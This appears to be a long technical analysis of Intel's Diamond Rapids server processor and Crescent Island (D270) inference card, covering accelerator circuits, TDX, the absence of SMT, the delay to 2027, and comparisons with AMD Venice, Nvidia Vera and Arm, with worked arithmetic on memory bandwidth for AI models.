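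Intel calls Xeon 6 the "best CPU for AI" and says it is the CPU most often found in servers with AI accelerators, but in those servers the accelerators do most of the AI work. The MLPerf Inference benchmark is better evidence of the CPU's own speed. In Intel's results from April 2025, Xeon 6 ran a set of AI models 1.9 times as fast, on average, as the previous generation. The largest Xeon went from 64 to 128 cores between the two generations, which probably accounts for much of the gain. The models included image recognition, which is weak evidence of how fast the CPU would rerank text, so buyers would have to test the models their agents use.

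### Circuits for routine work

Each fabric hub has two groups of accelerators, so the full processor has four groups. Each group contains QAT, DSA and IAA circuits, which take over routine jobs from the cores.

QAT (QuickAssist Technology) encrypts and compresses data. An agent's harness constantly exchanges encrypted messages with models and websites, but most are short and cores have their own fast encryption instructions, so QAT can help more with compression. Suppose an operator pauses 1,000 sandboxes per hour and compresses 2 gigabytes of memory for each before moving it to storage. If one core compresses 100 megabytes per second, each sandbox takes 20 seconds of core time, and the whole job keeps 5.6 cores busy on average. QAT could free nearly all of that time for agents, which is useful but only about 2 percent of the total core time on the largest Diamond Rapids.

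The Data Streaming Accelerator (DSA) copies, fills and compares areas of memory. An operator could use it to start sandboxes by copying a prepared template. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying a 2-gigabyte template would occupy a core for 0.2 seconds. With DSA, the core only has to submit the request and can then run another agent's tests. For copies of a few hundred bytes, submitting the request takes longer than making the copy. DSA also doesn't add memory bandwidth, so many large copies at once can still slow down programs running on the cores.

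The third circuit, IAA (In-Memory Analytics Accelerator), decompresses and searches database columns. If an agent asks which of 100 million orders had a refund of more than $100, IAA can decompress the refund column, compare each amount with 100 and return a list of matches. The database then reads only those orders. IAA can't do the kind of retrieval that took most of the running time in Raj and colleagues' tests, because that requires calculating how similar the numbers representing a question are to those representing a passage. The cores have to do this with AVX or AMX.

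Software such as a database or a compression library has to send work to all three circuits explicitly. Code that an agent has just written will almost never do this, so the operator's software for storage, networking and sandboxes is the most likely to use them.

### TDX and code that nobody has checked

Cloud companies usually run each customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others. A program called the hypervisor manages these machines and can normally read all their memory. With TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), the processor encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine with a separate key and blocks the hypervisor's access to its contents. A customer can also ask for a signed report on the software in the machine before sending it passwords or private data.

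TDX therefore protects a virtual machine from its host. With agents, operators usually worry about the reverse, that code in a sandbox will break out and attack the host. An ordinary virtual machine guards against this, and TDX doesn't make that protection much stronger. TDX can limit the damage after a breakout, because an attacker who controls the hypervisor can shut down the other protected machines but still can't read their memory.

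Suppose the coding agent that is fixing the refund bug installs a malicious software package. If the package runs in the same protected machine as the harness, and the harness holds the shop's database password, TDX doesn't isolate the package from the harness. The operator has to put the harness and the sandbox in separate machines. The operator also has to restrict the sandbox's network access, since TDX doesn't stop the package from sending the shop's source code to a stranger.

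Protection also uses more memory. Ordinary virtual machines can share one copy of identical data, but protected machines have different keys, so each needs its own copy. If 64 protected sandboxes load the same 50 megabytes of Python software, they need 3.2 gigabytes for it instead of 50 megabytes. They also can't share one copy in the last-level cache.

Diamond Rapids also supports TDX Connect, which extends the protection to devices. A protected machine can check a suitable GPU and then exchange data with it directly, without copying the data through unprotected memory. This could help a hospital whose agents send patient records to a model on a GPU in someone else's data center. Intel also keeps the older SGX, which protects only part of a program, such as the part that handles encryption keys.

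### One thread per core

Simultaneous multithreading, or SMT, lets one core work on two streams of instructions, called threads. Each thread has its own registers, but the two share the core's calculation units and caches. When one thread is waiting for data from memory, the other can use the calculation units. Diamond Rapids doesn't have SMT, so its 256 cores run 256 threads, while AMD's competing 256-core chip runs 512, as ServeTheHome points out.

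Suppose a thread keeps a core busy 60 percent of the time and waits for memory the other 40 percent. If two such threads wait independently of each other, both are waiting 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, and the core is busy the remaining 84 percent. It does 84 / 60 = 1.4 times as much work as with one thread, but each thread runs at only 70 percent of its original speed. Real gains are usually smaller, often 20 to 30 percent, because the threads also compete for cache space and calculation units.

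With a 25 percent gain from SMT, 256 cores do as much work as 320 without it. The gain matters only when there are more threads to run than cores. If 200 agents are running single-threaded tests, SMT adds nothing because each test has its own core. If 512 are running tests, a processor without SMT has to switch between them, so each test runs at half the speed of a core on average, compared with about 62 percent with SMT. SMT also does little for a tool that waits three seconds for a website, because the operating system gives the core to another program in the meantime.

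Intel's advertising for SC26 presents the lack of this feature as an advantage, with the phrases "single-thread strength" and "dedicated execution resources". This is partly justified, because a thread that has a core to itself runs at a more predictable speed, which helps an operator meet a target for the slowest one percent of the work. Keeping threads on separate cores is also safer. Since 2018, researchers have found several ways for one thread to infer secret data from another on the same core. Some cloud companies therefore never let two customers share a core, and the same caution makes sense for agents that run unknown code.

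But operators can also get these benefits on a chip with SMT, by switching it off or giving both threads of a core to the same customer. Diamond Rapids has no SMT, so its operators don't have a choice. Intel first removed SMT from the P-cores of its laptop and desktop chips, as Tom's Hardware recounts. Those chips also have E-cores, which can take on extra threads at low power, whereas Diamond Rapids has only P-cores.

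Cloud companies also have a commercial reason to want SMT, since many sell each thread as a "virtual CPU". They can sell 512 of these on the AMD chip and 256 on Intel's, although a virtual CPU that is only half a core does less work than one that is a whole core. Some software makers charge by the core, so SMT lets their customers do more work per licence.

Intel's management has largely accepted these arguments. In July 2025, Tan wrote to employees that giving up SMT had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. In January 2026, Intel told investors that it would "reintroduce multi-threading back into our data center road map". SMT will return with Coral Rapids, the successor to Diamond Rapids, according to Wccftech's *Intel NVIDIA Are Building a Custom Xeon CPU With NVLink Tech*. HotHardware expects Coral Rapids in 2028 and takes the decision to bring back SMT as a sign that business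 customers had complained about the low number of threads.

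## The delay to 2027 and the competing server processors

The trade press long expected Diamond Rapids in 2026, at about the same time as Venice, AMD's competing server processor. Intel now plans to sell it in 2027. Over the same period, Intel also dropped a cheaper version and raised the number of cores.

### From 192 cores to 256

The first detailed figures came from a leaked slide that an account on X posted in July 2025. It showed 192 P-cores on four tiles of 48, a power rating of 500 watts and 8 to 16 memory channels. Kundu (2025), in *Intel Diamond Rapids server CPU with up to 192 cores*, expected the chip in 2026. Zuhair (2025), in *Intel Confirms Next-Gen Diamond Rapids & Clearwater Forest Xeon CPUs*, reported that Intel had confirmed a 2026 release. However, Tom's Hardware wrote in June 2026 that Intel had never formally announced a release window. Intel may have mentioned the year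 only in passing.

Intel had planned two platforms for Diamond Rapids, one with 16 memory channels and a smaller one with eight (8CH). In November 2025, a spokesperson said, "We have removed Diamond Rapids 8CH from our roadmap", according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Cancels its Mainstream Next-Gen Xeon Server Processors*.

The eight-channel chip would have replaced the Xeon 6700P and 6500P, which are popular because their smaller socket and simpler motherboards cost less. ServeTheHome noticed that even in MLPerf Training, a benchmark for training AI models, more submitted systems used the 6700P than the larger 6900P that Intel aims at AI.

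The change doesn't reduce memory capacity. An eight-channel processor with two modules per channel takes 16 modules, and so does a 16-channel processor with one per channel. With 32-gigabyte modules, both have 512 gigabytes, but the 16-channel processor has at least twice the bandwidth. However, a customer who needs only 64 cores now has to pay for a larger socket and a more complex board. Intel said it would extend the 16-channel platform "down the stack", which means offering cheaper processors for it, but that doesn't make the board cheaper.

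AMD plans an eight-channel version of Venice for the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. Intel will have to rely on its existing Xeon 6 chips to compete in the eight-channel segment, possibly for a year or more.

The first word of a delay was a leak. On 24 April 2026, a leaker called Jaykihn said Diamond Rapids would launch in mid-2027, initially with 256 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* (2026) warned that most of this was unofficial. In June, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Intel confirmed 2027 and announced about 50 percent more cores than Xeon 6. Xeon 6 has up to 128 P-cores, so this implied 192, the same number as on the old slide. Tom's Hardware thought this suggested that the rumours of 256 cores were false, but Intel announced 256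 cores at Hot Chips less than three months later.

These dates fit ServeTheHome's suspicion that Intel added the larger version late, although the April leak suggests that Intel was at least considering it before Computex. A late change would also be fairly easy, since Intel could build a 192-core processor from the same chiplets by using only 12 cores on each core chiplet.

Better manufacturing may have helped too. If each core had a 97 percent chance of working, all 16 cores would work on about 61 percent of the chiplets (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61), while nearly every chiplet would have at least 12 working cores. A 192-core model could therefore use almost all of the chiplets, but a 256-core model could use only those with all 16 cores working. Intel might have announced 192 cores first and waited to announce 256 until it was confident that it could make enough fully working chiplets, but this is speculation.

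### Why the date moved

None of the Intel statements above gives a reason for the delay. In *Intel’s Diamond Rapids Xeon Slips to 2027 With 512 Cores*, Mujtaba blames several things, including manufacturing yields and the cancellation of the eight-channel version, but doesn't name a source for either.

Low yields are a plausible reason for the delay. A reader of ServeTheHome's report on the cancellation quoted Intel's finance chief, Zinsner, as saying in late 2025 that 18A yields were "adequate to address the supply" but too low for good profit margins. This suggests that Intel had a reason to wait, but also that it could have shipped chips if it had accepted lower margins.

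It is less clear how cancelling the eight-channel version would delay the 16-channel one, since dropping a product normally frees engineers. In January 2026, Intel told investors that it was concentrating on the 16-channel Diamond Rapids and trying to bring forward its successor, Coral Rapids. Kennedy (2026), in *Finding a Launch Date for Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids*, also writes that Intel cut the eight-channel platform to help bring Coral Rapids forward. If so, some of the freed engineers may have moved to the later chip.

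The manufacturing process may also explain the delay. The July 2025 slide listed 18A, but Intel now makes the cores on 18A-P, which entered risk production only in June 2026. A server processor made on 18A-P could hardly have gone on sale that year. Intel may have delayed the chip to use the better process, or the chip may have been late anyway and Intel used the extra time to switch. The slide may also have used "18A" loosely for both versions.

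### The rumoured 512-core version

The April leak also mentioned a 512-core Diamond Rapids that would follow a few months after the first models. Mujtaba writes that its cores are E-cores, but Tom's Hardware mentions only Panther Cove P-cores in its report on the leak and calls the larger chip a "dense" version in its June article. Both expect it to fit the same socket as the 256-core model.

Intel's August slides list at most 256 cores. With 512, each core would get 3.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, half as much as in the announced chip. That would be low for P-cores searching large indexes, but more reasonable for E-cores running many small sandboxes. It would also be slightly more per core than Intel's current E-core chip offers.

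### A running server in November

Diamond Rapids appeared in public at the SC26 conference in Chicago in November 2026. Roach found it at two booths run by Intel's partners, one of which had a running server. Intel advertised the processor on its conference page with a computer-generated picture but didn't show it at its own booth.

A running server shows that the chip can start up and run software, and that at least one partner has a working motherboard for it. Prototypes usually reach these necessary steps long before a processor goes on sale. The demonstration didn't establish the final clock speed, the power use or how many chips Intel can make.

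Intel still says only that Diamond Rapids will launch in 2027. A leak put the launch in the middle of the year, while ServeTheHome, reporting from Hot Chips in August, expected it in the second half. The launch date will be an imprecise guide to when customers can get the processor. Kennedy explains that large cloud companies often receive substantial quantities of a server processor before launch, while some processors launch when the maker has shipped very few. Microsoft, which has agreed to buy Diamond Rapids, could therefore be using it well before a smaller company can order a server.

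### AMD's Venice

AMD launched Venice, sold as the EPYC 9006 series, in July 2026. The largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 Zen 6c cores, which are compact versions of AMD's Zen 6 core. Unlike Intel's E-cores, which are a separate design from its P-cores, AMD's compact cores have the same basic design as the larger ones and differ mainly in running at lower clock speeds.

The Venice specifications in the table come from an AMD white paper (2026) and Tom's Hardware's launch report. The price comes from TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026).

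| | Diamond Rapids, largest version | EPYC 9996 (Venice) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 256 P-cores | 256 Zen 6c cores |
| Threads | 256 | 512 |
| Last-level cache | 1,280 MB | Up to 1,024 MB |
| Memory channels | 16 | 16 |
| Maximum memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| PCIe Gen6 lanes | 128 | 128 |
| Power | Only leaks: 500 W for 192 cores, later up to 650 W for the platform | Rated as "Default CPU Power", a new AMD measure |
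| Price | Not announced | $14,904, not final |
| Availability | 2027 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The two chips match in most rows because both companies depend on the same memory and connection standards. Intel's chip has 25 percent more cache, and AMD's has simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

If SMT adds 25 percent, as assumed earlier, each Panther Cove core has to be 25 percent faster than a Zen 6c core running one thread for the two processors to tie. This is possible, since Intel uses its large cores and AMD uses its compact ones. But 256 large cores need a lot of power to run fast at the same time, and Intel has not announced a power rating or a clock speed.

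Even when Intel gives a power figure, comparing it with AMD's will take some care. Processor makers usually state a thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat a server's cooling has to remove. For Venice, AMD replaced TDP with Default CPU Power. Buyers will have to check that both companies' figures cover the same thing or, better, measure the electricity the whole server uses.

By early December, Venice was much closer to customers than Diamond Rapids. In July, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that AMD aimed to release the 256-core model in the fourth quarter and would not have the full range out until 2027. Tom's Hardware published its own tests of two models on 10 November. Working chips had therefore reached reviewers on schedule, though this doesn't prove that ordinary companies could buy them.

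In those tests, a server with two EPYC 9996 chips was at best 93 percent faster than the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking*. The tests included Python, databases, compression and compiling, all of which coding agents commonly use. If the older server had two 192-core chips, part of the gain came from having a third more cores (256 / 192 = 1.33), and each core was 1.45 times as fast in the best test (1.93 / 1.33).

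AMD's comparison with Intel is less useful for judging Diamond Rapids. AMD claims up to 3.4 times the performance of a current Xeon. If that Xeon has 128 cores, AMD's chip has twice as many, and each core delivers up to 1.7 times the performance. Diamond Rapids also doubles the number of cores, so to match AMD's best case, its cores would need to be 70 percent faster than those in Granite Rapids. That would be an unusually large improvement for one generation, but AMD's typical advantage is probably smaller. eWeek pointed out in August that the real comparison has to wait for independent tests of Intel's chip.

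AMD's pricing also puts pressure on Intel. The EPYC 9996 costs $14,904, or about $58 per core. Buyers will compare any price for Diamond Rapids with that figure, and they may ask for a discount because Intel's chip runs fewer threads per core.

### Vera and Arm's AGI CPU

Nvidia took a different approach with Vera, designing each of its 88 cores for speed. The chip connects to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink-C2C, the company's own high-speed link. Vera's LPDDR5X memory has a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, or 13.6 gigabytes per second for each core, about twice as much per core as in Diamond Rapids or the largest Venice.

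Suppose that a Vera core is 1.5 times as fast as a Diamond Rapids core. A test run that keeps one core busy for 3 seconds on Intel's chip takes 2 seconds on Nvidia's, so each agent gets its result sooner and its GPU has less time to wait. But Vera can finish only 88 / 2 = 44 such runs per second, while Diamond Rapids can finish 256 / 3 = 85. Vera suits an operator who cares most about the speed of each agent, and Diamond Rapids one who has to run a very large number of them. (This ignores SMT-like features and the limits of memory.)

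Nvidia rates the link to the GPU at 1.8 terabytes per second in both directions combined. The 16.4-gigabyte KV cache from the bug-fix example would take about 0.02 seconds to move from the GPU to the CPU's memory over this link, compared with 0.13 seconds over a 16-lane PCIe Gen6 connection. An operator who moves caches constantly would notice the difference, but it is trivial if an agent then waits several minutes for a test.

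Published comparisons with Vera need some caution. AMD didn't run the six workloads in its per-rack comparison on Vera. It estimated Vera's performance by multiplying that of Nvidia's older Grace processor by 1.63, Vera's average advantage in selected Phoronix tests. If Vera is 2.2 times as fast as Grace in one workload and 1.2 times as fast in another, the estimate will be wrong for both. The newer tests by Tom's Hardware are better evidence. In those, the EPYC 9686F, a Venice model built for high clock speeds, outperformed Vera. AMD can thus offer fast cores as well as many cores, which makes Nvidia's choice of fast cores less distinctive.

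Nvidia's main advantage may be that it can sell Vera with its GPUs as a complete system, so many buyers will never compare the CPU separately with rival processors. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* (2026) predicts that Vera will enter the market with millions of CPUs attached to AI clusters.

Arm's AGI CPU lies between these designs, with 136 cores and a power rating of 300 watts, according to figures published by AMD (2026). That is about 2.2 watts per core, compared with about 2.5 for a 256-core Diamond Rapids at its leaked maximum of 650 watts. An operator can fit more processors into a rack with a fixed electricity supply if each uses less power, but watts per core does not measure how much work each core does.

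The AGI CPU isn't as far ahead of Diamond Rapids as its early announcement suggests. Kennedy writes that Arm introduced its Neoverse V3 core in February 2024, and that Amazon's Graviton5, which uses the same core, became generally available more than two years later. He expects the AGI CPU in very late 2026 or early 2027 and would count it as a 2027 product by Intel and AMD's standards. He also says Nvidia will have "launched" Vera several times before customers can buy a general-purpose server with it.

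Vera and the AGI CPU use the Arm instruction set, so programs compiled only for x86 don't run on them directly. This is a small problem for a coding agent that uses Python and open-source compilers, which have long supported Arm, but a bigger one for a bank whose agents have to call an old x86 program that nobody can recompile. x86 compatibility therefore gives Intel a real advantage over the Arm processors but not over AMD, whose processors also run x86 programs. Both companies stress it.

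### What Intel sells in the meantime

Until Diamond Rapids arrives, Intel's newest server processor is Xeon 6+, codenamed Clearwater Forest. It was the first server processor made on 18A. Its top model, the 6990E+, has 288 E-cores, and a server can hold two, for a total of 576 cores, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel introduces Xeon 6+ server processors, previews upcoming graphics cards* (2026).

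Intel says the chip has 30 percent higher performance per thread than AMD's EPYC 9965, the 192-core model that preceded Venice. Measuring per thread favours Intel because the AMD chip runs two threads on each core, or 384 in total, and they slow each other down when all of them are busy. If Intel compared fully loaded chips, its 288 threads did as much work as 288 × 1.3 = 374 AMD threads, slightly fewer than the AMD chip's 384. Customers who rent out single threads might still prefer the Intel chip, but those who want the most work from each processor would have little reason to.

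In October, Intel announced that some Xeon 6+ racks hold more than 46,000 cores and use 133.45 kilowatts. That corresponds to 160 processors with 288 cores each, or 80 two-processor servers. Such a rack uses 834 watts per processor, or 2.9 watts per core, including the power for memory, networking and everything else in the rack.

A coding agent keeps 22 percent of a core busy on average, based on measurements by Choi and colleagues. If an E-core were as fast as the cores in their test, the rack would have enough cores for more than 200,000 coding agents, but it would run out of memory first. Xeon 6+ has 12 memory channels, so with one 128-gigabyte module in each, the 160 processors have about 246 terabytes. At 2 gigabytes per sandbox, this is enough for about 123,000 agents, not counting the memory that the operating system and other programs need.

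The E-cores also get little memory bandwidth. Twelve channels at 8,000 MT/s deliver 768 gigabytes per second, or 2.7 per core. This is enough for agents that mostly edit files and wait for websites, but Diamond Rapids, with more than twice as much per core, would be better for searching large indexes. Intel has a good product for some agents today, but for work that needs the most speed and bandwidth it still offers Granite Rapids, from 2024.

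At the Open Compute Project summit in October, AMD presented its first EPYC processor with an interface for LPDDR memory, the type Vera uses, as Martin (2026) reported in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*.

### Late, but in a shortage

In a normal market, the delay would clearly hurt Intel. The 256-core Venice leads by roughly six months to a year, and server buyers are slow to switch once they have tested a platform and adapted their software to it. A cloud company that chooses Venice in early 2027 may keep buying it for years.

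In 2026, Intel could not make enough CPUs to meet demand, and ServeTheHome wrote that it was selling "just about everything it makes". If this continues, the delay to Diamond Rapids will barely reduce the number of processors Intel sells. Suppose Intel can make 100,000 large server processors per quarter and sell all of them, whether old or new. If the new chip would sell for $12,000 and the old one for $9,000, then over a delay of three quarters Intel would still sell 300,000 processors, but its revenue would be 300,000 × $3,000 = $900 million lower.

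Intel's own factories could also be an advantage. AMD, Nvidia and many others rely on TSMC and compete for its wafers. ServeTheHome argued after Computex that Intel avoids this bottleneck by making Diamond Rapids itself. A customer who can't get enough Venice chips might well take an available but slower Intel processor.

But Intel's own factories caused its shortage in 2026, so owning them doesn't guarantee supply. The shortage may also ease by late 2027, when Diamond Rapids reaches customers in large numbers. If TSMC and Intel both expand production and demand grows more slowly than forecast, customers will be able to choose between suppliers again, and the processor's speed, price and power use will matter much more than they do now. Limited supply is therefore a good reason to expect Diamond Rapids to sell, but only weak evidence that Intel will regain market share from AMD.

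### Coral Rapids and a Xeon for Nvidia

Coral Rapids, the next chip on Intel's roadmap, could also leave Intel less time to earn money from Diamond Rapids. The leaker Jaykihn dated Coral Rapids to mid-2028, only a year after the leaked date for Diamond Rapids, and added that Intel might bring it forward. Coral Rapids will bring back SMT, so a buyer who needs SMT and can wait a year might skip Diamond Rapids.

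According to the same leak, Coral Rapids will start with eight-channel models. These would fill the gap left by the cancelled version of Diamond Rapids, which would explain why Intel was willing to cancel that version. ServeTheHome calls Coral Rapids an "enormous family", which suggests many models for different buyers, whereas Diamond Rapids now has a single platform.

Intel is also developing Xeons for Nvidia. The two companies announced the partnership in September 2025, and Futurum Group's *Intel Q3 FY 2025* describes it as covering several generations of custom data center and PC products that use NVLink. Mujtaba reported in April 2026 that a custom x86 processor with NVLink was in development, but didn't say which Xeon generation Intel would base it on.

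Such a chip would connect an x86 CPU to an Nvidia GPU at speeds that Nvidia's customers can otherwise get only with its Arm-based processors. The bank with the old x86 program could run it on this chip and still transfer KV caches quickly. The chip would also let Intel sell CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems, where Venice is at a disadvantage because it connects to GPUs through PCIe. However, Intel would become partly dependent on Nvidia, which sells a competing CPU and can decide how strongly to promote each one.

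## Crescent Island: an inference card with large, slower memory

Crescent Island is meant for companies that want to run AI models in ordinary servers. It is a two-slot PCIe card that uses up to 350 watts and relies on the server's fans for cooling. Intel's own card has 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory, and partners can build cards with up to 480 gigabytes. HBM would be several times faster, but it needs more expensive packaging.

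The processor is a single piece of silicon. Intel's diagram shows memory connections along three of its sides, which HotHardware considered an enormous share of the chip. The processor can decode and encode video for models that work with images, but it has no hardware for 3D graphics.

*Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes a chip with 32 Xe3P cores. Xe3P is a major revision of the Xe3 design in Intel's current laptop chips. Each core has eight vector engines and eight XMX engines for matrix multiplication, and all the cores share a 32-megabyte L2 cache. Intel's Arc Pro B70 workstation card also has 32 cores and 256 XMX engines, so the new chip's advantage has to come from what each engine can do.

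LPDDR5X was designed for phones, where memory errors matter less than in a server that runs for months. Server designers who use it often store error-checking bits among the ordinary data, which reduces usable capacity and bandwidth. Crescent Island instead sends these bits over memory pins that normally have another purpose, and Mohan and Jiang expect no loss of capacity or bandwidth.

### The figures Intel added in October

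In August, Intel withheld the two numbers that matter most for the card's speed. ServeTheHome complained that the memory bandwidth was missing and guessed it would be 650 to 700 gigabytes per second.

On 12 October, at the Open Compute Project summit, Intel renamed the product line GPU D-series, whose first card is the D270. Intel gave a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second, more than twice that guess, and a peak speed of 1.3 petaflops in FP8, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* stresses that this speed is a theoretical peak.

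The bandwidth comes from a very wide memory connection. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) gives its width as 1,280 bits, or 160 bytes per transfer. With LPDDR5X running at 9,600 million transfers per second, that makes 1.54 terabytes per second, which fits Intel's figure.

This memory bandwidth is only slightly below that of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which ServeTheHome, quoting from memory, put at 1.6 to 1.79 terabytes per second. AMD's Instinct MI350P is much faster, at 3.6 to 4 by the same account. Calculation speed differs even more at the top of the market. Tom's Hardware puts each GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at a theoretical 17.5 petaflops, more than 13 times the D270's peak. But that system fills a whole rack, and few buyers will be choosing between the two.

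### Inside a matrix engine

An XMX engine contains a systolic array, a grid of small circuits. Each circuit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to the next circuit. Everything moves one step per clock cycle. (The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart that pushes blood onward.)

The depth of the array is the number of circuits a sum passes through before it leaves. Suppose a neural network needs the sum of 64 products and each circuit adds one product per pass. Intel's two previous GPU designs had 4-deep arrays, which add four products per pass, so they have to store the unfinished sum in a register and fetch it again 15 times. Crescent Island's 16-deep arrays add 16 products per pass and do this only three times, which saves energy and leaves the registers free for other data.

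A deeper array also takes longer to fill, and a short job leaves much of it empty. Prefill suits a deep array well because thousands of tokens can follow one another without a gap.

Each engine probably does 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, or 64 for each of the 16 steps. *Intel lanza la GPU D270 para supercomputación con 32 núcleos Xe* (Guerrero, 2026) gives a maximum clock speed of 2.5 GHz. At that speed, 1.3 petaflops works out at about 2,030 calculations per engine per cycle. This is close to 2,048, the number of calculations in 1,024 multiply-adds.

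### Why newer models store more and read less

A language model consists of many layers. Each layer has an attention part, where a token takes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains most of the weights. A "dense" model such as Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) uses every weight to process each token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token. Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token.

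Training divides the work among the experts, often in ways that people can't easily interpret, and not by subjects such as law or chemistry. The next token may need a different set of eight experts, so the operator has to keep all 384 in memory even though most are idle at any moment.

About 32 billion of Kimi K2's parameters are active for each token. That is 3 percent of the total, slightly more than 8 / 384 = 2 percent, because all tokens share the attention part and some other weights. A short calculation separates the two groups:

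shared + experts = 1,000 billion

shared + experts / 48 = 32 billion

The solution is about 11 billion shared parameters and 989 billion in the experts, of which each token uses 21 billion.

Intel's case for the card rests on newer models needing more memory but reading less of it per token. According to Mohan and Jiang, the weights an operator has to store grew by a factor of 7.5 from Llama 2 70B to Kimi K2, while the bytes read per token fell by a factor of 4.4. They conclude that "capacity and bandwidth have decoupled". If so, a card with a lot of moderately fast memory suits new models better than one with a little very fast memory.

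Part of the change comes from number formats. The two ratios fit if Llama 2's weights take up two bytes each and Kimi K2's take up one. Llama 2 then needs 140 gigabytes of memory, and the GPU reads all of it for every token. Kimi K2 needs about 1,000 gigabytes, of which the GPU reads 32 per token. But an operator can round Llama 2's weights to one byte too. With the same format for both models, stored weights grew about 15 times and the weights read per token fell by a factor of 2.2. The need for capacity is therefore even stronger than in Intel's comparison, and the drop in bandwidth needed is about half as large.

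### How fast one card can write

At 1.5 terabytes per second, a D270 can read 32 gigabytes of active weights 47 times per second, so one user of a model that size gets at most 47 tokens per second. Mohan and Jiang's chart includes mixture-of-experts models that read between 3 and 78 gigabytes per token, for which the limit ranges from 500 down to 19 tokens per second.

The table applies the same division to three models. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. The FP4 row assumes a "microscaling" format, in which 32 four-bit numbers share one eight-bit scale factor, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average.

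| Model and format | Weights stored | Weights read per token | Limit for one user | Cards needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 16-bit | 140 GB | 140 GB | 11 tokens/s | One 160 GB card |
| Llama 2 70B, FP8 | 70 GB | 70 GB | 21 tokens/s | One 160 GB card |
| Kimi K2, FP8 | 1,000 GB | 32 GB | 47 tokens/s | Seven 160 GB cards |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, FP8 | 235 GB | 22 GB | 68 tokens/s | One 480 GB card |
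| Qwen3-235B-A22B, FP4 | 125 GB | 12 GB | 128 tokens/s | One 160 GB card |

Kimi K2 needs several cards. If they work one after another, each holding some of the layers, the limit of 47 tokens per second applies. The operator can also split every layer across eight cards, which together read 12 terabytes per second. In theory, this raises the limit to 375 tokens per second, but the cards then have to exchange results within every layer. If a model has 60 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange over PCIe takes 20 microseconds, this adds 2.4 milliseconds per token to the 2.7 that reading takes, and the limit falls to about 200 tokens per second.

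The card can do about 870 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory (1.3 × 10¹⁵ / 1.5 × 10¹²). A one-byte weight needs two calculations per token, so with a single user the matrix engines run at less than 0.25 percent of their peak. To reach that peak, the card has to use each weight for about 430 tokens before it reads the next one.

With a dense model, prefill easily exceeds that number, but decode reaches it only if the operator serves 430 users at once. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, each expert processes only one token in 48 on average, so it takes 430 × 48, or about 20,600, tokens to give each expert 430. Prefilling the 20,000-token prompt from the bug-fix example nearly reaches that. In decode, no operator could serve 20,600 users at once on one card, because their KV caches would not fit.

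Reading those caches also takes up bandwidth. The card can read the weights once for all users, but for each new token it also has to read that user's own cache. If an operator promises every user 20 tokens per second, each pass can take at most 0.05 seconds, in which the card can read 75 gigabytes. Four of the 100,000-token caches from the earlier example take up 66 of those gigabytes. If the card had to read a full 480-gigabyte memory for every token, each user would get three tokens per second.

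The rest of the memory is useful only for data that the current pass doesn't need, such as idle experts and the caches of agents waiting for a tool. Agents therefore suit the card better than chatbots do, since an agent's cache can stay in memory through a long test run without using bandwidth. However, Intel's chart counts only weights, so it understates the bandwidth that long conversations require when many agents write at once.

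Diamond Rapids will have slightly more bandwidth than the card, at 1.64 terabytes per second with the fastest memory modules. With 128-gigabyte modules, it would have room for all of Kimi K2 and could generate at most 51 tokens per second for one user. Its peak speed in matrix calculations may also be similar to the card's. A current Xeon core does 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle with 8-bit numbers, the same as the estimate for one XMX engine, and Diamond Rapids has 256 cores while the card has 256 XMX engines.

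On paper, the largest Diamond Rapids could replace a D270, but its cores would have little time left for the agents' tools. It would also draw 500 to 650 watts, according to leaks, and a server has room for eight cards but usually for only one or two CPUs. The card's appeal depends on its price and on how close its software gets to the peak figures.

### Which models fit on which card

Intel advertises the D-series for models with up to 300 billion parameters on a single card. In FP8, a model of that size takes up 300 gigabytes. It fits on a partner's 480-gigabyte card, with 180 gigabytes left for KV caches, but not on Intel's own 160-gigabyte card. In FP4 with shared scale factors, it takes up 159 gigabytes, which would leave hardly any room for caches on Intel's card.

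Intel also claims that more than a trillion parameters fit on eight GPUs. This is true of its own cards, which have 8 × 160 = 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, because a trillion parameters in FP8 need 1,000 gigabytes.

A buyer has several options for running the 300-billion-parameter model in FP8. The table assumes that a 480-gigabyte card keeps the full bandwidth. The bandwidth figures for Nvidia's card come from ServeTheHome, and its 600-watt rating comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott az Intel Crescent Island GPU-ja* (2026).

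| | Memory | Bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 480 GB partner card | 480 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 350 W |
| Three Intel cards | 480 GB | 4.5 TB/s | 1,050 W |
| Four Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards | 384 GB | 6.4–7.2 TB/s | 2,400 W |

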